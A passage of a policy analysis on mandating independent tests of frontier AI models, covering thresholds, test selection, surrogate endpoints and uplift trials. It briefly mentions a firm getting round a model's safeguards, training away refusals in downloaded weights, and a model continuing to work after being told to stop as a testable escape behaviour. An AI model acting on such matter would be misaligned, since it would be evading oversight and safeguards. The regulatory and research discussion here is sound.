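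OpenAI also objects to differences between states. Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that the company favours "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws add up to a national standard. Fifty different state trials would waste a lot of money and produce results that nobody could compare, but the Massachusetts bill uses the same definitions as the other three laws, and no other state requires evaluations that could conflict with it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard anyway.

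Fowler also compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. The comparison fairly conveys how much work each involves, but a car inspector applies the state's standards, whereas an Illinois auditor relies heavily on a safety plan the developer wrote.

Anthropic's support is some evidence that a frontier developer could comply, since the rule would apply to Anthropic too, but it is weaker evidence that the rule is good. A company that already pays for outside reviews loses less from the rule than a competitor that doesn't, and may gain if its competitors face the same costs.

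In testimony on AI bills in Massachusetts, the Cato Institute argued that evaluation criteria go out of date almost as soon as they are introduced, so states will measure and report inconsistently. Amendment 471 avoids writing an outdated test into law by leaving the methods to evaluators. However, two evaluators may then use different methods and reach conclusions that cannot be compared. A common core of tests that officials revise every year would address both problems better than either a fixed list or leaving the choice entirely to evaluators.

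### Voluntary tests and federal bills

Federal testing in the United States is still voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework to test how well advanced models can hack, and the White House completed the framework by August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that talks on the next steps were under way. The framework concerns cyberattacks, so it does not fill the gap in evidence about biological weapons.

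The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the government, has a budget of $15 million. That is less than four times the fee a drug company pays the FDA to review a single application. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for at least $100 million a year and a mandatory review before release.

Sexton's best evidence is an episode from June 2026, when the US government issued an export control order against Anthropic's model Fable 5 that in effect suspended access to it worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. It can evidently already block a model, but it has no settled test for deciding when to do so, so a company can't know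 what evidence would prevent such an order or end it.

Two proposals from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would create a more regular process, in which the government licenses private bodies to check developers' safety claims. The proposals are the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill they introduced in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, a body that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that neither proposal requires anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough. Still, the emergency power would attach more serious consequences to a test result than the Massachusetts provision does.

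State laws could also face federal resistance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, even as a consensus has begun to form around published safety plans.

Britain has a public testing body, the AI Security Institute, but developers have no general legal duty to submit their models to it. Business Quarter reported in *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (December 2026) that the government had declined to make such testing compulsory. Australia's standards bill is still a proposal. In both countries, and at the federal level in the United States, a developer can still refuse a test if it expects an unfavourable result.

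### How much computing power should trigger a test

A law that requires tests needs a trigger, the event or threshold that makes a test compulsory. Most rules for frontier AI begin with the amount of computation used in training. A common rule of thumb estimates this amount by multiplying the number of weights in a model by the number of word fragments in its training data, then by six. By this estimate, a model with a trillion weights reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion word fragments, and the American threshold of 10^26 after about 17 trillion.

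The main advantage of this trigger is that a developer can calculate before training begins whether a model will meet it. It doesn't require agreement on how dangerous the model is, and an outsider with data-centre records could check the calculation.

But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of California's vetoed SB 1047 expected its fixed threshold to go out of date and miss efficient smaller models. They were right about the direction of progress, since small models have repeatedly matched much larger predecessors. A fixed threshold can also become too broad, because more models well behind the frontier will cross it as computing gets cheaper.

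A regulator can reduce both errors by revising the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament, and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In Massachusetts, the attorney general could only send the legislature recommended changes each year. California legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but replaced that power with an annual report.

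The revenue threshold in the American laws creates another gap. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and billions from investors could train one of the world's most capable models without having to undergo an independent audit or evaluation. The exemption protects small companies from heavy costs, but revenue is a poor measure of size in an industry where developers spend far more than they earn. A threshold based on spending on computing would work better.

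### When a changed model counts as new

Developers keep changing their models after the first training run. The Massachusetts text adds the developer's later training to the total, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 2 × 10^25 in later training would cross the threshold. Without this rule, a developer could stop the first run just short of the threshold and add dangerous abilities afterwards.

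California's law and its successors require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its own safety plan. A developer could therefore skip a new assessment after a series of small updates, even if together they made the model much more capable.

A calendar trigger avoids that argument. In Massachusetts an evaluation would be due every 120 days, however the developer described its updates. But a model released the day after one evaluation could be in use for nearly four months before the next. If releases fall at random within the cycle, the average wait is 60 days, and the public report may come a month or more after that. Evaluators could shorten the wait by testing the developer's next model before release, since the provision gives them access to its most capable models, but it doesn't require them to do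 this for every release.

The EU code calls for lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points the developer may define by time, computing power, stage of development or who has access to the model. It calls for a fuller assessment before the model goes on the market. A regulator could ration expensive trials in a similar way, by requiring a quick automated test of every significant update and a new trial with people if the score rose sharply. This would work only if the quick test was good at detecting the danger, so officials would have to check it from time to time by running the full trial on a model that had not triggered one.

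Outsiders change models too. Suppose a small company downloads a frontier model's weights and trains away its refusal to discuss weapons. Training the original took more than 10^26 operations, but the Massachusetts definition of a frontier developer covers only somebody who used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train a model. The small company isn't covered, even though its copy may be more dangerous than the original. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

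It makes more sense to test the original model as an attacker would use it than to extend the testing duty to everyone who modifies it. Thousands of people modify models and many are anonymous, so the wider duty would be unworkable. Before a developer publishes a model's weights, an evaluator should remove the safeguards, add some training on the dangerous task, and then measure how much the model helps with it. A regulator would learn little about what people could do with the downloaded version from a test that counts the developer's filters as protection.

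The timing of tests also matters more for open models. The EU requires evaluations of open models that pose systemic risk, although it exempts other open models from some paperwork. The Massachusetts provision treats a model on the company's servers the same as one that anybody can download. If an evaluation 100 days after release finds a problem, the company can still fix a model on its own servers, but it can do almost nothing about copies that people have already downloaded. The law should therefore require testing before a company publishes a model's weights, even if it lets companies sell other models before testing them.

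### Models that never leave the company

A developer may use its most capable model internally for months, and a law that applies only after public release does not cover that use. The EU Act largely excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. California's *SB 53*, by contrast, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the developer decides what to assess.

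The Massachusetts provision goes furthest. A developer's risk report must cover any internal model whose capabilities "materially exceed" those of its public models. The evaluator gets access to the most capable models and must consider how well those models automate AI research, a use that a developer is likely to try internally first. The developer first judges which internal models meet the "materially exceed" threshold, but an evaluator who has used them can publicly disagree.

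## Choosing what must be tested

The EU AI Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that it gives little guidance on what those are. Someone still has to turn a word like "cyberattacks" into a specific study with a specific endpoint.

### From a harm to an endpoint

To choose what must be tested, a regulator can name the harm, write down the path by which a model could cause it, and find the step where the model's contribution is most uncertain. It can then turn that step into a question with an endpoint and specify, before the test, which result would change its decision.

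Nuclear engineers have long drawn paths like these, working either back from an accident to its possible causes or forward from a single failure to its possible consequences. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the equivalent work for frontier AI nascent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) presents one of the more complete methods, developed using cyberattacks as the example. It involves estimating the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.

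Some invented figures show how this leads to a test. Suppose the harm is extortion by criminals who break into companies' networks. Each of 1,000 gangs tries twice a year, and a successful attack costs the victim $5 million. A gang has to find a weak spot (50% chance), turn it into a working break-in (10%), reach valuable files without anyone noticing (40%) and get the victim to pay (50%). Multiplying the four gives a 1% chance per attempt, so 20 attacks succeed each year and do $100 million of damage.

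A new model could help at any of these steps. Officials are fairly sure that it would raise the chance of the first step to no more than 70%, which would add at most $40 million a year to the damage, and that it would make little difference to the last two. They don't know how it would affect the second. If the chance of that step stays at 10%, nothing changes, but if it rises to 60%, the damage grows by $500 million a year, so the second step is the one they should test.

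The trial would then measure how often people of ordinary criminal skill can turn a weak spot into a break-in, with and without the model. The endpoint could be the share of attempts that succeed within a week on a copy of a real network. Each extra percentage point costs victims $10 million a year. Stronger safeguards that cost $50 million a year and cancel out the model's help would therefore pay for themselves once the model raises the success rate by more than five points, to above 15%. The regulator can set that threshold in its order before the trial, as the FDA did with its limits for diabetes and asthma drugs.

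The multiplication is crude, because easier break-ins may attract more gangs, and companies may use the same model to find their weak spots first. Murray and colleagues take their estimates from panels of experts, who give ranges instead of single numbers, and they concede that there is little data on actual harm to check the results against. But even a path with poor numbers helps in choosing a test, because it shows which unknown matters most. Murray and colleagues also describe a different approach by Rodriguez and others, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents. Experts picked out the steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's total resources, and the researchers then measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those steps.

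A developer can determine much of the outcome by how it words the question. Under Meta's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the question is whether a model would "uniquely enable" an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. In the extortion example, a model that raised the second chance from 10% to 30% would triple the damage, but it would not uniquely enable anything, since some gangs could already do it. The same review recommends that Meta identify the individual steps of each path more precisely.

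Some paths to harm involve no attacker, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) avoids the common term "threat modeling", which implies one. If the harm is a model escaping its developer's control, the uncertain step might be whether the model keeps working after being told to stop, and the endpoint would be how often it does.

### Which tests are worth ordering

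A regulator that follows this procedure for several harms will have more candidate tests than anyone can run. It can rank them by the value of information, which is how much better off society can expect to be if the regulator decides with the test result instead of without it.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $2 billion in harm, and a $50 million mitigation would prevent all of it. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The mitigation is worth paying for when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2.5%, because 2.5% of $2 billion is $50 million.

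Suppose first that officials put the chance of danger at 5%. Without a test, they would mitigate every time, at a cost of $50 million per model. Of 1,000 such models, 50 would be dangerous. The test would catch 40 of these and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 safe ones. Mitigating the 135 flagged models would cost $6.75 billion, and the ten dangerous models it missed would cost $20 billion. The average cost would be $26.75 million per model, so the test would save about $23 million per model.

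If the chance that a model is dangerous is only 0.5%, officials without a test would do nothing and expect to lose $10 million per model. Of 1,000 models, five are dangerous and the test catches four. Officials using the test pay to mitigate the roughly 104 models it flags and suffer one disaster, for an average cost of $7.2 million per model, about $2.8 million less than without the test.

If a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous before testing, the test has no value, because officials would mitigate whatever the result. A model that passes would still have an 8.7% chance of being dangerous, well above the 2.5% threshold for mitigation.

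| Chance of danger before the test | Decision without a test | Chance of danger if the test flags the model | Chance of danger if it does not | Value of the test before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Do nothing | 3.9% | 0.1% | $2.8 million |
| 5% | Mitigate | 30% | 1.2% | $23 million |
| 30% | Mitigate | 77% | 8.7% | Nothing |

The regulator subtracts the cost of each test from its value and requires the tests with the most left over. A $5 million trial would be well worth its cost if the chance of danger were 5%, but not if it were 0.5%. This test is worth the most, about $34 million, when the chance is 2.5%, the point at which officials are least sure what to do. It can change a decision only when the chance is between about 0.3% and 10%. The most frightening risk may therefore be a poor candidate for testing, if officials already have enough reason to insist on safeguards.

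A test's value also depends heavily on its accuracy. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing. A cheap test that catches half of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones is then worth nothing, because a model that passes still has a 3.2% chance of being dangerous. A better test that catches 95% and wrongly flags 5% is worth about $40 million, and it is still worth $4 million if the initial chance of danger is 30%.

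Cheap tests can still save money if they come first. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) proposed a fast automated test that seldom misses a danger, followed by a thorough test of any model that looks worrying. Suppose the test in the table costs $5 million, and a nearly free test catches 95% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 30% of safe ones. If each model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, officials would run the expensive test on only a third of models, at an average cost of $1.7 million per model. If the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, the value of testing would fall by only about $0.6 million, because the reduction in false alarms nearly makes up for the extra misses.

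EU law requires a similar weighing of benefits and costs. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable for its purpose and no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and its burdens must not clearly outweigh its benefits. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to compulsory AI tests. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity. They think a suitable test should be realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, since a test that every model passes, or every model fails, has little value.

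They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, shows the model the sections of code where somebody has planted a flaw. A model that fails even with this hint is unlikely to manage a real attack, but one that succeeds may have needed it. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work, and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to be the most expensive. They suggest a regulator might start with the cheapest test, though this saves less as models improve, because fewer of them fail it.

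Mougan and colleagues call it an open challenge to weigh the information a test provides against the burden it imposes. The value-of-information method would do this, but it needs a prior, the probability of danger that officials assume before the test, and for many AI risks nobody can defend one. If one expert says 0.5% and another says 30%, the same trial is worth either a few million dollars or nothing, so officials can't use the method to rank tests. An official who wants a particular test can choose the prior that justifies it. The method also requires accuracy figures, which are just as hard to get because no regulator has a collection of models known to be dangerous on which to check whether a test catches 80% of them.

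No method that does without a prior solves this problem well. Officials could choose the plan with the smallest loss in the worst case. In the example, mitigating every model never costs more than $50 million, while relying on the test costs $440 million on average if the model is dangerous. Under this rule, officials would therefore mitigate every model without testing, whatever the risk. It is more useful to ask whether the experts' estimates fall inside the range where a result would change the decision. If most do, the test is probably worth running, even though nobody can say exactly how much it is worth. If the estimates are scattered far outside the range on both sides, a small exploratory study should come before an expensive mandate.

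### When a test measures a stand-in

Most practical tests measure a surrogate endpoint, which is quicker or cheaper to observe than the harm itself. A heart trial from the 1980s shows how misleading a surrogate can be.

Survivors of a heart attack who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and some drugs suppress the extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that suppressing them seemed like a way to save lives because an extra beat can turn into a fatal heart rhythm. But as the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged, nobody knew whether treatment reduced the risk of death.

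The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, enrolment began in June 1987. Researchers first gave the patients a drug and kept those who responded, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already worked, as measured by the surrogate endpoint, for everyone in the comparison.

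The researchers stopped giving patients two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients taking them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

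Extra beats did predict death, but that didn't mean removing them would prevent it. A trial that measured only extra beats would have made the drugs look successful. Commercial interests may also have made people too confident. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Holman's view that the episode was a case of massive sponsorship bias by the drug industry. A company that chooses the surrogate is likely to choose one on which its product does well.

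A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models, is also a surrogate, though it is often unclear for what. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in roughly the same order, but safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. Some of them may measure different parts of a broad idea, but a regulator that required "a bias benchmark" would still get very different results depending on which one the developer picked.

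One popular choice is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial models. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks, so a developer might improve a model's bias score simply by making it better at reasoning. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites similar work by Gringras, who found that results on one safety benchmark barely generalised to others.

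*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found common gaps in whether they measured what they were supposed to. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns policymakers against treating benchmark results alone as proof of safety. It adds that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is meant to cover.

Before a benchmark replaces a trial with people, somebody should run both on several models to check whether models that score higher also give people more help with the dangerous task, and whether a safeguard that lowers the score also lowers that help. CAST is a warning that the second check can fail even when the first passes. For example, a developer could train its model to refuse every question on a published list but leave it just as useful to someone who words the request differently.

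California made a similar mistake with self-driving cars. From 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report each year how often a test car "disengaged", meaning the automatic system failed or the safety driver had to take over. The count depended on how cautious the drivers were and where the company tested, as well as on how safely the cars drove. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would look less safe than one that let its cars carry on.

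California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) acknowledges that the reports were not meant for comparing companies. The reports also stopped when a company moved from testing to commercial service. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* agrees with commenters who wanted to replace the reports because they could include routine events unrelated to safety.

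New rules in April 2026 ended the requirement to report disengagements. Companies must instead report system failures, cars that get stuck in traffic, hard braking, crashes and total miles, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must report a braking event if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Hard braking matters because 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions.

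These measures depend less on a driver's judgment, but companies could still game them. Engineers could make a car brake just below the limit, even when it ought to stop faster. Crash reports should help expose this, since a car that brakes too gently will hit things. A regulator that must use surrogates should likewise order several that are hard to improve together without making the product safer, and keep counting the real harm wherever it can.

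### Who writes the list

A legislature can write the required tests into a statute, which makes them hard to evade but also hard to update. It can also let a regulator choose the tests, have each developer propose tests for the regulator to approve, or leave the choice to an evaluator, as the Massachusetts provision does. China's regulators set the size of the question bank and the pass mark but let companies write the questions.

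Chemical law provides some evidence on how these choices work out. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) choose which chemicals companies had to test, but the agency needed evidence of risk or exposure before it could order the tests. According to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, the EPA had to find either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and people or the environment had substantial exposure to it. The EPA also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary.

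The EPA ordered very little testing. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) reported that the agency had complete test data for only six chemicals and took more than two years on average to finalise a proposed test rule. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991) counted 22 chemicals with test results. The EPA had assessed 13 of them and concluded that three were dangerous. By 2005 it had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on sale when it began its reviews in 1979. A voluntary programme did better on basic data. Companies agreed to cover about 2,800 chemicals, but they declined to provide testing for 300 others on the original list. Congress gave the EPA broader powers to order tests in 2016.

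Under REACH, the European Union's chemical law, any company that makes or imports a chemical must register it and supply a standard set of safety data. The more tonnes it makes or imports per year, the more data it must supply. For the most demanding tests, which apply from 100 tonnes a year, the company must submit a testing proposal before it starts, as CIRS Group's *19 Testing Proposals Under REACH Registration Set for Approval* explains. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) invites public comments and then decides whether to approve the proposal. This review is partly meant to avoid unnecessary experiments on animals.

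REACH produced far more testing. By the end of 2016 ECHA had decided on 953 testing proposals, some of which covered several studies, and companies had also submitted thousands of new test results that needed no proposal. ECHA examined another 161 proposals in 2024, according to the National Law Review, and 108 in 2025, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). The American figures are for chemicals and the European ones are for proposals and studies, so a ratio between them would not be meaningful, but the gap is too wide to be explained by the difference in units.

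However, REACH led to fewer tests than officials had forecast. In 2003 they expected companies to run 2,893 animal studies of harm to unborn offspring. By early 2016 companies had submitted 369, and ECHA had ruled on 467 proposals for more. Companies often argued that they could skip a test or use data on a similar chemical instead. Some of these arguments were good and spared many animals, but others left gaps in the evidence. According to CIRS Group's 2025 summary of ECHA's follow-up of its information requests, about 30% of cases had gone to national authorities for enforcement because the company had not supplied the information.

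The main lesson for AI is that the duty to test should begin automatically, without an official having to prove danger. If an AI regulator had to find an "unreasonable risk" before ordering a trial, it would have the EPA's problem of needing evidence of risk to order the tests that would provide it. Training compute can trigger the duty automatically, as tonnage does in Europe, though both are similarly rough guides to danger.

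The European way of choosing the tests also looks better than the alternatives. A law could name the harms and require each developer to propose a test for each one, with a path and an endpoint like those in the extortion example. The regulator could accept the proposal, change it or impose its own test. Developers know their models best, and having to defend proposals in public would discourage the weakest ones. But the process would have to be much faster than Europe's. ECHA had until December 2012 just to prepare draft decisions on the first batch of proposals, which companies filed by 30 November 2010. An AI regulator would need to answer within weeks. If it suspects that developers will overwhelm it with paperwork, it would also need to treat any proposal it hasn't answered by the deadline as refused.

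The regulator would also need staff who can recognise when a test is too easy to pass. *Certified Safe* recommends that regulators build a private collection of evaluations over time, partly to check whether companies' experiments are reliable. If the regulator's test finds a danger that the developer's chosen test did not, the regulator has a good reason to reject the developer's next proposal.

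### Whether AI measurement is ready for law

Many people who accept the case for testing still object that AI measurement is too immature to write into law. If a legislature had required companies to report scores on the BBQ bias benchmark, for example, the scores would have reflected something closer to reasoning ability than bias, and companies would have spent money raising them. Anthropic favoured compulsory testing in principle, but wrote in 2024 of the standards for it that "it's not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". It wanted only a small set of required tests, and warned that regulations tend to pile up because they are hard to remove.

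An immature test can still be useful. In the value-of-information example, a test that misses a fifth of dangerous models can be worth $23 million. But the less accurate test, which catches half of them, is worth nothing at the same prior, and nobody can currently say with confidence which of the two a given AI test resembles.

That is a reason to keep tests and pass marks out of the statute, but not to delay requiring developers to test, because measurement improves when people have to use it. Anthropic suggested an initial period of practice runs to find out whether tests work, are feasible, and can be checked by a third party. Regulators would also learn how much results vary when two teams test the same model.

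Developers can also make the weaknesses of a test easier to see. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that they should state and defend the main assumptions behind their evaluations. In the extortion example, one assumption would be that the people in the trial are as skilled as real criminals. If the developer cannot defend that assumption, officials know which part of the study to improve and know not to treat a low success rate as proof of safety.

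### Harms nobody has listed

Everything described so far starts with a named harm, so it will miss harms that nobody has thought of. California's 2018 rules on testing driverless cars, for example, dealt with crashes, disengagements and cyberattacks. Then driverless cars began stopping in the middle of San Francisco's streets, sometimes for hours, and blocking emergency vehicles. The county transportation authority collected reports of emergency calls about these incidents in a January 2023 letter. The DMV knew of the incidents only from social media and the news, because its rules did not require companies to report them. Since 2026, companies have had to report how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks.

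Nobody can calculate the value of looking for an unknown harm, because nobody can estimate how likely it is or how severe it would be. A regulator that funds only tests with a calculated value will never fund such a search. It should set aside part of the budget beforehand, perhaps a tenth or a fifth of evaluators' time, for work with no required endpoint. Evaluators would try unusual uses of the model, investigate odd real-world incidents, and challenge the developer's declared assumptions. They should report what they tried as well as what they found, so that the next team does not repeat it. The diabetes trials are encouraging because they revealed harms and benefits that the FDA had not been looking for.

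An open search also produces false alarms. If evaluators check 100 behaviours and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can expect five alarms from a harmless model. So a finding from the search should lead to a second test designed to confirm it before any penalty. If that test confirms the danger, it joins the list with its own path and endpoint.

The regulator also has to remove tests from the list, or it will grow until developers treat it as paperwork. The requirement to file disengagement reports lasted 12 years, and its last revision took 20 months from first draft to final rule. An AI regulator could review its list every year, and also whenever a serious incident involves a harm the list doesn't cover. Each test could expire after perhaps two years unless the regulator gave a reason to keep it.

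The regulator should drop a test when no plausible result would change a decision. Models may have become so capable that officials assume the danger and require safeguards whatever the test shows, as in the 30% case. The regulator should then test the safeguards instead. Or a cheaper test may have proved just as good at predicting the outcome.

Officials should be careful about dropping a test that every model passes. The test may be too easy, but developers may also be taking precautions because they know it is coming, and they might stop if it were dropped. The regulator could instead run it on a few models chosen at random, which costs less and preserves most of the incentive.

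When a test expires, the duty to test for that harm should continue, and the developer should have to propose a replacement. An AI regulator should keep the old test in force until it has agreed on a better one, because experts may argue about the new method for years. Between 2011 and 2014, European officials could not agree on which of two animal studies companies should use to test whether chemicals harm reproduction. Draft decisions on 216 cases went to the European Commission, which put them on hold until the law changed in 2015. The old study was imperfect, but it would have produced some evidence during those years.

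## Designing the experiment and setting its size

Once a regulator has chosen a harm and an endpoint, it can order four main kinds of study. An automated evaluation gives the model tasks to do on its own and scores the answers. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. A misbehaviour test gives the model a chance to break the rules and counts how often it does. A staged release gives some users access first and compares them with users who are still waiting. An automated evaluation may take days, while an uplift trial can take more than a year to prepare and run.

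### Testing the model alone

For an automated evaluation, researchers write tasks with checkable answers, choose an exact version of the model, give it the tools a determined user would have, and run each task several times. They also need scores from human experts for comparison. In Zhang's biology study, models working alone scored 49% on one test of molecular biology, while experts with ordinary internet access scored 33%.

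Researchers can repeat this kind of test cheaply on every new model, but tests become less useful as models improve. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hardest tasks.

Scores on separate tasks can also exaggerate what a model can do from start to finish. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could plan a complete procedure for assembling DNA. The models could handle many of the individual operations but did not reliably produce a working plan. The failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned, and only somebody who already knew the procedure would have spotted the mistakes.

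Developers can also train on any fixed set of questions. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) argues that a valid test needs a precisely defined field of use, a minimum standard, and samples drawn at random from that field. The people training the model must receive no information about the samples. A regulator could meet this last condition by having evaluators write new tasks after training ends.

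Even a perfect score does not show whether a person could get the right answers from the model and act on them.

### Trials with people

Researchers begin an uplift trial by recruiting people who resemble the users they are concerned about. They randomly assign them to work with or without the model, give both groups the same time and equipment, and have graders judge the results without knowing who had the model. Researchers cannot recruit actual terrorists, so they have to do some guessing about who would resemble them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns that organisations may resort to using their own employees, who may have more technical skill than many attackers.

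The eight-week trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* is the largest run in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

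The main endpoint was whether a participant finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). On growing cells alone, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher share completing 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

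AI made a much bigger difference to tasks done on a computer. Zhang studied 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI, and the headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, while the other 47, who could program, were each randomly assigned to one group.

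In a third study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model by having 527 non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had the model from the start, one had only a search engine, and one wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

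The researchers set the threshold for concern beforehand. The model had to improve at least one measure of plan quality by 10% of its scale, and the improvement had to be statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. The developer, Amazon, then gave the model extra safety training and updated its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold.

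This comes close to what a mandate would require, since a numerical result led to a specific fix and a new test. But people who revised their plans had an extra day as well as the model, and no group revised its plans without the model, so the study cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the extra time. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

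### Why benchmark scores and laboratory results disagree

One explanation for the weak laboratory result is that text cannot teach manual skills. Both groups in the eight-week trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard for this reason. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

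Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). To assemble the DNA, people first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those in the laboratory. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of these succeeded.

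Up to 41% of the people who began the laboratory work correctly finished it. If everyone in the AI group who requested materials had begun correctly and finished at that rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. It matters a good deal which explanation is right, because better models can give better advice but may not do much to improve poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes.

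People may also use a model less effectively than they could. On the molecular biology test where models alone scored 49%, the novices in Zhang's study scored 25% with the models' help. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work.

The measured uplift also depends on what the control group is given. On one of Zhang's eight task sets, AI made no clear difference, possibly because the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. Researchers who give the control group the most useful document will measure little uplift, even if most people could never have found that document without AI.

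### What a null result leaves open

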